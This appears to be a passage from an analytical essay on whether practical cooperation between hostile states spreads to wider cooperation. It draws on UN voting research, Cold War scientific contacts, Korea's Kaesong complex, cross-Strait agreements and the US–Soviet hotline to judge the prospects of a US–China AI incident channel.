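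Votes may not show what a government wants in foreign policy, because states vote in blocs and donors use aid to win votes. Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2021), in *Do intergovernmental organizations have a socialization effect on member state preferences?*, interviewed diplomats from European Union countries, who described meeting every morning during Assembly sessions to agree on how to vote. A German official recalled lobbying Cyprus when it wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia. If Cyprus gives way, its score moves closer to Germany's, though its opinion may not have changed.

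In her dissertation, Bondanella then examined which features of organisations matter. She analysed 145,888 dyad-years, mostly from the last part of the Cold War, and related each pair's voting score to the organisations the two states had shared five years earlier. The delay makes it less likely that similar interests led to the shared membership. She also compared each pair with itself over time, which accounts for any constant friendliness between the two states, but not for a thaw that leads them first to join more organisations and later to vote alike.

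The number of secretariat and technical divisions in shared organisations had a larger effect than ministerial bodies did, and the effect of ministerial bodies was no longer significant once she included both. She had expected meetings of ministers to matter most, because ministers can change policy. The result is consistent with Mitrany's view, but she counted only the divisions that existed on paper, and a technical division may be busy or nearly idle.

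Pairs of autocracies and mixed pairs converged more than pairs of democracies, although she had also expected democracies to influence each other most. Democracies may already have been so alike that they had little room to converge. This is some evidence against Haas's pessimism about unlike regimes, at least on foreign policy positions.

All these effects are very small. Sharing about 150 more committees, working groups and divisions in total, a fairly large increase of one standard deviation, raised two states' score by about 0.01. Because each year's score depends heavily on the previous year's, a permanent increase would build up to roughly 0.03 on a scale that spans two points. A new US–Chinese AI channel would add one body, or perhaps a handful. *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence* (Taninchev 2015), a later article by the same scholar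 under a new surname, again found that organisations with more interaction bring member states' interests closer, although some evidence ran against one of its three predictions.

For a better measure, Chelotti and colleagues used the speeches that governments give each September in the UN General Debate. EU members do not coordinate these speeches, and one German diplomat called them the most sovereign thing a country does at the UN. The researchers used a computer program to place each country between the EU and Russia, or between the EU and the United States, based on how closely its wording resembled each side's.

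They then used the stages of joining the EU to test whether governments had changed their views or were only bargaining. A government that merely wants membership should move toward EU positions while it is applying and drift back once it has joined. Instead, new members moved closer after they joined and did not drift back. This is better evidence of changed preferences than similar votes are, but it comes from the most favourable setting for such change, and China is offered nothing similar. The EU is the most institutionalised international organisation, it admits only democracies, and its diplomats meet constantly.

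### Did Chinese officials change their minds?

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, distinguished persuasion from "public conformity without private acceptance". In his book *Social States* (2008), he applied the distinction to China's part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000. He separated three processes. Newcomers may copy an institution's routines because they do not yet know how else to operate there. They may go along with the group to gain standing or avoid embarrassment, without changing their opinions, or they may be persuaded.

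Johnston's main example of conformity is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. China signed it although a ban on testing would hold back the modernisation of its small arsenal, and he did not think that material rewards or threats could explain the decision. Chinese officials worried that blocking a treaty most of the world wanted would damage their country's image. This concern gave them a reason to sign without requiring them to change their view of nuclear weapons.

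His main example of persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asia-Pacific governments that began in 1994. Chinese diplomats at first suspected that other states would use it against China. Within a few years, Foreign Ministry officials who worked on the forum were arguing that such talks were good for China.

Johnston relied partly on interviews, and diplomats have reasons to sound cooperative when they talk to a foreign scholar. To guard against this, he also looked at what they argued inside their own system. Even if he is right, the persuaded officials were a small group in one ministry, and they had changed their minds about multilateral security talks, not about one-party rule. Chinese officials who run an AI channel might similarly become its advocates in Beijing, which would be useful, but still lose the argument to the military or the party leadership.

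### Do agreements breed agreements?

Kinne (2013), in *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, studied bilateral economic, military, cultural and environmental agreements. He found that two states were more likely to sign one if they had agreements with the same third countries, if they signed many agreements in general, or if they resembled each other's existing partners. He argues that this is partly because existing agreements provide information about the states that signed them. For example, if Singapore had AI testing agreements with both the United States and China, each could learn that Singapore considered the other a tolerable partner and see what terms the other would accept.

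Kinne shows that in 1960 agreements on science and technology in Europe clustered inside the two Cold War blocs. By 1970 some crossed between the blocs, with France as a bridge, and by 1980 they covered almost the whole continent. The growth was across pairs of states, not across subjects. Selection is a problem here too. Earlier agreements may have made later ones easier, but relations between the blocs also improved during much of that time.

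Kinne and Peinhardt (2024), in *Bilateral treaty networks*, came closer to testing spillover between subjects by examining whether defence cooperation agreements and investment treaties made each other more likely between 1980 and 2010. In many cases they found that one kind made the other less likely. This contradicts the simple theory, under which a pair of states that signs one kind should be more likely to sign the other because it has built trust or has more to lose. Governments use defence agreements to build groups of like-minded partners, while rich states use investment treaties to set terms for poorer ones. A country with many defence agreements is harder to treat as a junior partner, so it is less likely to get an investment treaty. The study also found some positive spillover. For example, two states whose sets of investment treaties grew more similar became more likely to sign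 a defence agreement.

So an agreement on one subject can make an agreement on another less likely, even when the states involved are not hostile. The study provides less evidence about enemies, because states sign defence cooperation agreements mostly with countries they trust.

### What a cleaner test would need

A researcher would first need a record of relations between two states before they began to cooperate. The evidence would be stronger if the cooperation began for a reason unrelated to any wish for better relations, such as a flood on a shared river. But the flood itself might bring the two states together, so the researcher would also have to compare them with other rivals that suffered a similar flood and had no joint body to deal with it.

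To measure the result, a researcher would need more than votes and signatures. They would also need to know what officials said in private before and after the first agreement, from internal papers or confidential interviews, and whether strain in that agreement led officials to seek another, as Schmitter's test requires. The sample would have to include many pairs in which a democracy faced a hostile authoritarian state of similar power. But since 1945 the only close parallel to the United States and China has been the United States and the Soviet Union, and statistical methods can do little with one case.

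## Did Cold War contact between scientists change Soviet policy?

The Soviet case, which historians can follow closely, is the best evidence that technical contact can change what an authoritarian government does. American and Soviet physicists met for thirty years to discuss nuclear weapons, and in the 1980s some of the ideas from those meetings became Soviet policy. Scholars still disagree about how much the meetings contributed to the change.

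### From Pugwash to the Central Committee

The meetings began in July 1957, when about twenty scientists from both Cold War blocs gathered in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences soon became regular. Participants spoke for themselves, so they could try out ideas that negotiators could not, but many also advised their governments.

The Americans brought the idea of arms control, that enemies could agree to limit certain weapons while remaining enemies. Adler (1992) argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share theories of cause and effect, played a key role in turning this idea into an international practice. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders based their expectations partly on the experts' abstract models, which gave the experts unusual influence.

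Missile defence is the usual example. American scientists made the counterintuitive argument that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them, leaving both less safe. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit such systems. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited them.

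The political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) to study how such ideas spread on the Soviet side. He concluded that scientists and activists working across borders "at times" played a crucial role by supplying information and ideas to a closed society and encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones. Reviewing the book, Abrams (2001) thought the argument powerful and noted that Evangelista had compared it with other explanations.

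The Communist Party decided which Soviet scientists could take part in meetings with Western scientists. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash proposed a meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disagreements in the official talks on a nuclear test ban. The head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to ask the party's Central Committee before he could send a delegation, according to files cited in *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995). The party still controlled this in December 1980, when a top-secret resolution by party secretaries approved talks with American scientists on arms limitation and ordered the Academy to submit its delegates' names and instructions for confirmation. The Bukovsky Archive (2016), an online collection of Soviet documents, has translated the resolution under the title *US and Soviet Academies of Science*.

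Unlike the steel associations and trade unions in Haas's theory, these scientists therefore could not campaign for anything. But they could learn the arguments, get to know the Americans and wait for a leader who wanted their advice.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In December 1984 the Central Committee invited Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev took power three months later and made Velikhov a close adviser. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran describe what followed in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026). All three took part, so they are well informed but not neutral.

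In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American opponents of a test ban had long argued that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing in huge, deep caverns, which they said would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 300. The Soviet government distrusted American demands to inspect suspicious sites on its territory.

Better seismology offered a way around both problems. Explosions stand out from earthquakes at higher frequencies than seismologists normally used. In September 1979, a Norwegian station recorded a distant earthquake and a small Soviet test of half a kiloton at almost the same time. The earthquake dominated the low-frequency record, but the test showed up as a sharp spike at higher frequencies.

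At a conference in Copenhagen two months after the moratorium began, Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it", he said, although he did need the government's. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint seismic stations around the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Velikhov consulted his colleagues, sought the government's approval over the weekend, and signed. On 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment and began setting up three stations around the test site.

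The moratorium was already eleven months old when the stations opened, so they cannot have caused it. But the Soviet government did become more open to inspection, and that openness extended to other sites. In 1987 Velikhov took members of Congress to see one of the stations and then arranged a visit to a large radar in Siberia that the US government said violated the ABM Treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began tearing the radar down. In July 1989 American scientists measured radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser. Velikhov then took them to a closed city that produced plutonium, a visit that von Hippel and his co-authors regard as the first step toward a 1994 agreement to stop making plutonium for weapons.

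This was widening, but it is less clear that it was functional spillover, because the seismic stations would have worked just as well without the radar visit. It looks more like cultivated spillover, with Velikhov as the broker. But unlike the High Authority, which had its own powers under a treaty, Velikhov could arrange access only because Gorbachev let him.

Evangelista found in a 1995 article that after 1989, when the Soviet political system opened up, scientists and activists were freer to promote their policies but less successful at getting the government to carry them out. In the old system very few people could reach the leader, but a leader who agreed with them could act at once. The same campaign in the United States fits this pattern. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to halt all but the smallest American nuclear tests if the Soviet Union did the same,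 and supporters then needed six years to get a moratorium through the Senate.

### Was it the economy?

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) argues that Soviet leaders changed policy largely because they could no longer afford the old one. Soviet growth halved between 1975 and 1980. The Soviet economy had never been much more than half the size of the American one, and in the decade before Gorbachev took office it grew about one percentage point a year more slowly. Defence consumed 15 to 20% of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, compared with nearly 8.7 million in the United States.

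Brooks and Wohlforth accept that Gorbachev's circle had new ideas, but think the ideas gained influence because of the decline. They test this by looking at Soviet hard-liners, who knew about the economic trouble but had little interest in Western thinking. If contact with the West had been essential to the change in policy, the hard-liners should have fought to keep the old one, but most did not. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said, "We simply lacked the power" to oppose so many flourishing states. The head of the Military-Industrial Commission told colleagues that they needed a treaty cutting strategic arms "like we need bread and water".

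Much of this testimony dates from after the Soviet collapse, when retreat may have looked more inevitable than it had at the time. Still, these men wanted to blame Gorbachev for the collapse, so they had a strong motive to claim that the country could have carried on.

The timing is harder for Brooks and Wohlforth to explain. By their own account, Gorbachev at first planned to raise military spending and escalated the war in Afghanistan to try to win it. They date his radical turn to about 1988, when his economic programme had failed and the budget deficit was approaching 9% of output. But the Americans had set up their seismometers two years earlier. A shortage of money gives a government good reason to build fewer missiles, but it doesn't obviously explain why it would let a foreign environmental group monitor its test site. Part of the explanation is probably that the moratorium required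 little sacrifice and embarrassed President Reagan, and that the stations made it more convincing.

The ABM Treaty is harder to explain by economic decline, because by one CIA estimate the Soviet economy had peaked relative to the American one only two years earlier. But Moscow had another motive to sign, since the Americans were ahead in missile defense technology.

Both explanations can be true if decline made Soviet leaders want to end the arms race and the scientists influenced how they went about it. This is consistent with Brooks and Wohlforth, who accept that ideas may matter a great deal for "more finely grained decisions". But contact would then explain the smaller part of the change. It would also have less effect in China if the leadership there believes that it is catching up in AI and does not need a way out of the race.

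### The official agreements after Afghanistan

The United States also tried cooperating with the Soviet Union on a much larger scale. As part of détente, the relaxation of tensions in the early 1970s, the two governments signed 11 agreements on science and technology, covering subjects such as space, health, energy, housing and the environment. These agreements were much closer to Mitrany's programme than discussions of warheads among a few physicists, because the tasks were useful and mostly uncontroversial.

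The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. A month later, American officials described their response at a hearing of the Helsinki Commission, a US body that monitors human rights commitments in Europe. They had postponed three high-level meetings, on agriculture, housing and health, and withheld electricity-generating equipment that American engineers had built for a Moscow institute. The State Department was reviewing every event planned under all 11 agreements. It stopped a Soviet delegation on science policy because a deputy minister was leading it, but let in experts on fire-resistant buildings for humanitarian reasons.

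President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, told the hearing that the exchanges had been going better than before. He credited them with wastewater technology that would have cost the United States $55 million to develop, and with saving about $10 million and up to two years of work on nuclear fusion. He said the government had chosen to cut them anyway to show Moscow how seriously it took the invasion.

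The Carter administration left the agreements themselves in force so that cooperation could resume later, but the Reagan administration let the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology lapse in 1982. It also suspended the extension of the transport agreement after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, according to *U.S.-Soviet Relations*, a White House paper in the Reagan Library. The agriculture agreement remained in force but inactive. The hotline and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea stayed in use throughout.

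At least one cut had a financial rather than a political cause. The two academies' own exchange of individual researchers fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (National Research Council, 2004) attributes the fall to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the visits.

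The American academy also suspended joint workshops in February 1980, after the Soviet government exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to Gorky. It did not resume them until 1985. But it exempted a new series of talks on arms control, which began during some of the worst years of the Cold War and had reached about thirty meetings by 2004. Mitrany would have expected work on housing and crops to survive and talks about nuclear weapons to collapse. Harmless cooperation was easy to suspend, perhaps because neither government would be in danger without it. If so, an AI agreement is more likely to last if it deals with something that frightens both sides than if it is merely useful.

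### Helsinki: human rights by bargain

In 1975 the United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act. Moscow wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders. Western governments wanted commitments on human rights and on freer movement of people and information, and they got them in the same document. This was linkage, because no technical task had run into trouble for lack of human rights commitments, and the clauses on borders would have worked without them.

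The political scientist Daniel Thomas made the best-known case for the Act's influence in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001). He argued that communist governments signed it to gain recognition and expected to ignore its human rights promises. Dissidents then formed groups to monitor those promises, Western activists and politicians took up their reports, and repression did the governments more harm. In his view, this helped bring down communist rule in 1989.

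The early results were grim. Yuri Orlov, the physicist who founded the Moscow monitoring group, was serving a seven-year labour camp sentence by the 1980 hearing, and arrests forced the group to disband in 1982. The historian Stephen Kotkin, in *Uncivil Society* (2009), doubts that dissidents were decisive even in Eastern Europe. He argues that outside Poland there was little organised opposition, and that the communist establishments brought themselves down through incompetence and debt. Brooks and Wohlforth's figures are a reason to doubt that dissidents were decisive in the Soviet Union too.

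Thomas's argument requires only that citizens could hold their rulers to an agreement they had signed, not that the rulers changed their minds. That makes it more plausible than gradual persuasion, but also a poor model for an AI agreement, because Chinese officials know what happened to the governments that signed.

The American academy's boycott over Sakharov was a second attempt at linkage, and it achieved little while it lasted. By 1985 the academy's leaders concluded that their contacts in Moscow were too weak to help anyone. The head of the Soviet Academy publicly admitted in 1988 that many scientists had suffered unjustly, but by then Gorbachev had already let Sakharov go home.

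### Changed policy, unchanged values

Fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the ABM Treaty, and twenty-nine before American seismologists reached Kazakhstan. Velikhov got approval for their visit in only a weekend. The long wait was mostly for a different leader, and the scientists could have done little to shorten it. Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists may be laying similar groundwork, but at the pace of AI development they are unlikely to have three decades. Von Hippel and his co-authors concede that the present governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists, but they hope this could change as unexpectedly as it did in 1985.

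Some Americans wanted much more than arms control. According to the National Research Council, the US government hoped from the start that exchanges would help Soviet society slowly become more like America's. The council also states that scientific cooperation "undoubtedly contributed" to the Soviet Union's unravelling, because visiting researchers saw how much better open science worked. It offers little evidence for this beyond the idea's plausibility, and the academy it belongs to ran many of the exchanges. *The Way to the Rubicon* (Yungblud, 2022) more cautiously finds that the agreements of 1972 to 1974 shaped how the two powers competed but did not guarantee that their systems would converge.

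Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet general staff, shows how far policy can change without a change in values. He came to believe that his country could not afford to keep confronting NATO, and he served as Gorbachev's military adviser while the government cut its forces. When the coup of August 1991 failed, he hanged himself and left a note saying that everything he had worked for had been destroyed.

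In some respects, the policy change has outlasted the political opening that made it possible. Russia is once again an authoritarian state and a U.S. rival, and in 2023 it withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Yet von Hippel and his co-authors write that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with the ban since 1998. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia of small secret tests, but neither has produced any evidence.

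## What happened when Korea and Taiwan tried practical cooperation first?

Scientific exchange with the Soviet Union was a side activity for Washington, but South Korea in 1998, and Taiwan and China in 2008, put practical cooperation at the centre of their policy toward a hostile neighbour. They planned to begin with easy matters and leave security and sovereignty for later. Few governments have come closer to trying Mitrany's programme between a democracy and a dictatorship.

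### The Sunshine Policy

Kim Dae-jung became president of South Korea in February 1998 and announced the Sunshine Policy. *South Korea's Economic Engagement toward North Korea* (Lee and Moon, 2016) describes the policy as functionalist and lists its rules: easy tasks before difficult ones, economics before politics, private organisations before governments, and giving before taking. Earlier governments had made trade depend on political progress, so each military incident undid what trade had achieved. Kim promised to keep trading even if the North provoked him. A North Korean submarine entered southern waters in June 1998, but South Korean tours to Mount Kumgang, a resort in the North, still began that November.

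Kim expected trade to relieve poverty in the North and encourage its leaders to open the economy, which would make it easier to reduce military tension. He also promised not to absorb the North. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2000) he recalled that Pyongyang had at first suspected "a deceitful plot to bring it down", and said that his government's consistency had overcome this suspicion. Pyongyang had some reason to be suspicious, since a policy meant to bring "opening and reform" to a closed dictatorship might well endanger it.

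### The Kaesong Industrial Complex

The largest project was an industrial park at Kaesong, just north of the border, where South Korean companies would employ North Korean workers. A Hyundai affiliate and North Korea agreed on it in August 2000, two months after the two countries' leaders held their first summit. The political breakthrough therefore came before the main economic project, although the Kumgang tours had come before both. The breakthrough was also partly bought, because Seoul had secretly paid Pyongyang large sums to secure the summit.

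Kaesong did produce some functional spillover. Before the factories could open, the North had to pass a special law for the industrial zone, and the two armies had to clear mines and allow traffic through the demilitarised zone. The North Korean military resisted but eventually gave way, so the project led two hostile armies to cooperate, though only over a narrow strip of land.

Manyin (2016), in *The Shutdown of the Joint North/South Korean Kaesong Industrial Complex*, gives the South Korean government's figures for the park's growth.

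| Year | South Korean firms | North Korean workers | Output ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 11 | 6,000 | 15 |
| 2007 | 65 | 23,000 | 185 |
| 2010 | 121 | 47,000 | 323 |
| 2012 | 123 | 53,400 | 470 |
| 2013 | 123 | 52,329 | 224 |
| 2015 (to October) | 124 | 54,357 | 470 |

*The Kaesong North-South Korea Industrial Complex and the Future of Northeast Asia* reports an early projection that the complex would have 1,500 firms and 350,000 workers within five years. Seoul began to hold back the expansion after the North's first nuclear test in October 2006. Roh Moo-hyun, then president, had continued Kim Dae-jung's policy of separating economics from politics, so the separation was already breaking down before its opponents took office.

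The companies paid wages in US dollars to the North Korean government, which probably passed only a fraction to the workers. In 2015 the government received about $120 million from the Kaesong park in wages, taxes and fees. This gave Pyongyang a strong reason to keep the park open, but no obvious reason to let it change anything else.

Relations worsened after the conservative Lee Myung-bak became president in 2008 and made economic help conditional on nuclear disarmament. That July a North Korean soldier shot and killed a South Korean tourist at Mount Kumgang, and Seoul stopped the tours. In March 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*. An international investigation blamed the North, which denied responsibility. Seoul then cut off all trade except at Kaesong.

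Trade between the two Koreas rose from $1.8 billion in 2007 to $2.7 billion in 2015, according to Lee and Moon, partly because the statistics count both the materials going into Kaesong and the finished goods coming out. Over the same period, Kaesong's share of that trade rose from about a quarter to more than 99%, so cooperation became concentrated in one fenced site even as its volume grew.

In April 2013 the North withdrew its workers in protest at American and South Korean military exercises, and the park stood idle for about five months. Before it reopened, the two governments agreed to keep it running "under any circumstances". Two and a half years later, in February 2016, President Park Geun-hye of South Korea closed it after the North's fourth nuclear test and a rocket launch. The North expelled the remaining South Koreans, froze their assets and cut two military hotlines.

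Park's government justified the closure by saying that the North had spent the industrial park's revenue on weapons. Her unification minister claimed to have proof and then retracted the claim, as Kang (2016) reported in *Controversy over Gaeseong wage claim escalates*. In December 2017 a panel appointed by the next government found no evidence that the revenue had funded weapons, according to VOA's *No Proof Industrial Park Cash Funded North Korea Weapons*. The panel also found that Park had ordered the closure "unilaterally and verbally", without formal discussion in her administration. The revenue could still have helped the weapons program indirectly, because dollars that paid for food imports would have freed other money for missiles.

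### From the liaison office to two hostile states

Moon Jae-in, elected in 2017, wanted to resume engagement, but United Nations sanctions by then prohibited most joint ventures with the North, so he relied on summits instead. In 2018 the two governments signed a military agreement to reduce the risk of clashes and opened a liaison office in Kaesong, where officials from both sides worked in the same building. The North blew up the building in June 2020. According to the data project North Korea in the World, the North said it did this because Seoul had failed to stop activists sending balloons over the border. In September 2026 a Seoul court ordered North Korea to pay about $32.6 million for the building (Kim 2026, *North Korea ordered to pay $32 million for destroying inter-Korean office*), but collection seems unlikely.

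In December 2023 the North's leader, Kim Jong Un, declared that the two Koreas were hostile states. His government then cut the road and rail links and disbanded the bodies that had handled relations with the South. *Peace First* (Choi 2026) says the two armies now have no working mechanism for managing a crisis. This is spill-back in Schmitter's sense, and it undid more than the Sunshine Policy had added, because Pyongyang also gave up the goal of unification, which both sides had professed for decades. In November 2026 it published a constitution that no longer mentions peaceful unification and treats the South as a separate country (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

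Seoul has lowered its aims. President Lee Jae Myung, in office since 2025, calls for a "peaceful two-state relationship", with unification still the eventual goal. Critics at a forum in Seoul in November 2026 said this could make the division permanent (Park, 2026, *Experts warn 2-state approach could make Korean division permanent*). Lee's nominee for unification minister, Hong Ihk-pyo, still wants to start with working-level contacts (Jung, 2026, *Unification minister nominee vows pragmatic North Korea policy*), but Pyongyang is refusing all dialogue.

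### Across the Taiwan Strait

Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang, the Taiwanese party friendlier to China, became president of Taiwan in May 2008. The two governments do not recognise each other, so semi-official bodies negotiated for them. The talks relied on the "1992 consensus", a formula under which both sides accept that there is one China and, in the Kuomintang's version, each decides what that means. Beijing also wanted to start with practical matters. Two senior Chinese officials, Jia Qinglin and Dai Bingguo, stressed that economics must come before politics, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2008).

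Within two years the negotiators had signed 12 agreements, including ones that opened direct air and sea links and allowed Chinese investment in Taiwan. By 2015 there were 23. Sun (2012), in *President Ma Ying-jeou's Strategies to Promote ECFA in Taiwan*, singles out the Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement of June 2010, which lowered tariffs. China reduced them on 539 kinds of goods and Taiwan on 267, so here too the side with political hopes made concessions first. The agreement also committed both sides to further talks on goods, services, investment and settling disputes. The governments had planned these talks from the start, so they did not need problems in technical cooperation to create pressure for them.

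Beijing hoped the trade deal with Taiwan would lead to closer political ties, according to The Japan Times' *New era for cross-strait relations* (2010). Chiang (2011), in *Cross-Strait Economic Integration in the Regional Political Economy*, judged that Taiwan would gain economically in the short term but that the agreement favoured China's political intentions in the longer term. In October 2013 Xi Jinping told a Taiwanese envoy that the two sides could not keep passing their political differences from generation to generation.

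Democratic South Korea had hoped that trade would change the dictatorship in the North, but in Taiwan's case it was the dictatorship in Beijing that hoped to use trade to bring a democracy under its rule, and many Taiwanese recognized this. Ma's government did keep trade formally separate from the question of Taiwan's political status. The South China Morning Post's *Smart politics* points out that Taiwan's negotiators secured the agreements without accepting Beijing's own "one China" principle.

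The first follow-on agreement to cause serious trouble covered services, which provided nearly 60% of Taiwan's jobs. Negotiators signed it in June 2013, but it needed the legislature's approval. On 17 March 2014 a Kuomintang legislator declared the committee review finished after about half a minute. The next evening students broke into the chamber and occupied it for more than three weeks, in what became known as the Sunflower Movement. They left after the speaker promised to pass a law on supervising agreements with China before the services agreement went any further. The legislature never ratified the services agreement.

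Not all of the protesters' complaints were resistance to political spillover. Some protesters feared for small businesses that would face Chinese competitors, and others were angry mainly at how the Kuomintang had handled the review. But these complaints would probably not have drawn such large crowds if the partner had been Japan.

In January 2016 Taiwan's voters elected Tsai Ing-wen, whose Democratic Progressive Party is more sceptical of China. She did not endorse the 1992 consensus, and after she took office in May Beijing suspended official contact. Most of the agreements stayed in force, so flights and trade continued, and for some years this looked like encapsulation. But in 2024 China withdrew tariff cuts on 146 kinds of Taiwanese goods and blamed the independence stance of Tsai's successor, Lai Ching-te. By then it had become a case of capture, since Beijing was using the trade agreement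 to put political pressure on Taiwan.

### Did attitudes converge?

Taiwan is unusual in having good data on this question. The Election Study Center at National Chengchi University has asked people since 1992 whether they consider themselves Taiwanese, Chinese or both. The center reports that it drew on more than 13,000 interviews every year from 2008 to 2015.

Fewer people answered "both" or "Chinese", whereas more should have if contact had produced a common identity. "Taiwanese" overtook "both" in 2008, with a little under half of respondents. The Taipei Times (2015) reported that by the end of 2014, after six years of agreements, "Taiwanese" had reached 60.6%, then a record, and "both" was at a record low of 32.5%. Support for independence was also at a record high of 23.9%.

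The "Taiwanese" share had been rising since 1992, when it was 17.6%, and might have risen just as fast without the agreements, so its rise does not show that contact pushed people away. The years after official contact ended are no clearer. The share was slightly lower in 2019, at 58.5%, and peaked at 64.3% in 2020, after China's crackdown in Hong Kong. It was 61.7% in 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The safest conclusion is that practical cooperation did not visibly slow a trend that Beijing wanted to reverse.

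In a 2026 poll, 58% of Taiwanese rejected the "one China" principle, down from between 72% and 77% in four surveys from 2019 to 2023, according to Domino Theory. Support for political talks with China also fell, to 61.6%, the lowest in the series, Focus Taiwan reported. A different organisation commissioned the 2026 poll, which may account for part of the change. New agreements between the governments cannot explain the drop in opposition to the principle, because official contact was frozen at the time.

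Identity also differs from political values, since someone may feel both Taiwanese and Chinese and still want to keep elections. North Korea and mainland China have no comparable free polls, so nobody can measure whether attitudes there moved toward the democratic side. Lee and Moon believe that contact changed how North Koreans saw the South and taught some managers how markets work. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin, and the North Korean government was able to declare the South an enemy without its citizens' agreement.

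### Failed, or cut short?

South Korea's Unification Ministry has at different times criticised both cooperation with the North and its end. In its 2010 white paper, the ministry called the Sunshine Policy a failure because ten years of exchanges and billions of dollars in aid had neither changed Pyongyang's behaviour nor improved North Koreans' lives, according to VOA's *South Korea Formally Declares End to Sunshine Policy*. Sangbo Park, writing for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, goes further, arguing that separating aid from politics made the security situation worse. In February 2026 the ministry, now under a progressive president, called the closure of the Kaesong joint industrial park "self-inflicted" and blamed both conservative and progressive governments for failing to reopen it, as Kim (2026) reported in *Seoul laments 'self-inflicted' closure of joint industrial park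 with North Korea*.

Lee and Moon make the fullest case that South Korea stopped too soon. In October 2007 Roh and the North's leader, Kim Jong-il, agreed on a much wider programme, including joint fishing grounds in the West Sea, where their navies had fought. This would have extended practical cooperation to waters under military dispute. But Roh had less than five months left in office, and his successor did not honour the agreement. Moon Chung-in had advised both presidents who ran the policy, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he is right about the timing.

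The 2006 nuclear test is harder to explain on this view, since it came at the height of engagement. Lee and Moon regard it as a protest against the Bush administration. If so, cooperation between the Koreas could not affect the dispute that mattered most. Lee and Moon also attribute the lack of attacks on the South under Roh to the North's economic dependence. But trade in 2009 was nearly as high as in Roh's best year, and the *Cheonan* sank the following March. Defenders of this view could reply that aid, which had fallen by about 85% since 2007, mattered more to the North's leadership than trade.

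North Korean records would be the best evidence for deciding between the two views. They might show that officials at Kaesong had asked for wider cooperation and that Pyongyang was considering it until Seoul changed course, or that the leadership had decided from the start to take the money and fence off the park. Moon Jae-in's later attempt doesn't settle the question, because sanctions kept him from offering the economic half of the policy.

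For Taiwan, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after the agreements and compare those who gained from them with those who didn't. Shu Keng, of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, has proposed studying groups with business on both sides, whose commercial interests might slowly turn into political loyalty. If their views had moved toward Beijing's while the rest of the island moved away, more time might have mattered. But the agreements also needed everyone else's consent, and a policy that takes decades to work has to survive many elections, while South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term.

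## Why did the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement last without widening?

North Korea cut two military hotlines with the South in 2016, but Washington and Moscow have kept theirs since 1963. The American and Russian navies have also worked under common rules, set by the Incidents at Sea Agreement, since 1972. The Washington–Moscow hotline and the agreement are probably the closest precedents for the US–China AI incident channel. Both are clear cases of encapsulation, since they lasted for decades with only marginal changes.

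### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could take many hours to arrive. The two governments agreed in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to create a direct link. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), whose text the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published, reserves the link for emergencies. It requires each government to set up the part on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its leader.

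The hotline used teleprinters to carry text rather than speech, so leaders could read a translation before they answered. According to Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organisation, the main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a back-up radio link through Tangier.

The hotline was first used in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to explain to Moscow why American aircraft were heading toward the war zone. It was used again during the 1971 war in South Asia and the 1973 war in the Middle East, and President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

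The two governments improved the hotline's equipment several times. They agreed to add satellite circuits in 1971, and facsimile machines in 1984 so that leaders could send maps and charts, as Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) explains. Neither change extended the link to new subjects or gave it any authority. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said the line still existed but was not in use.

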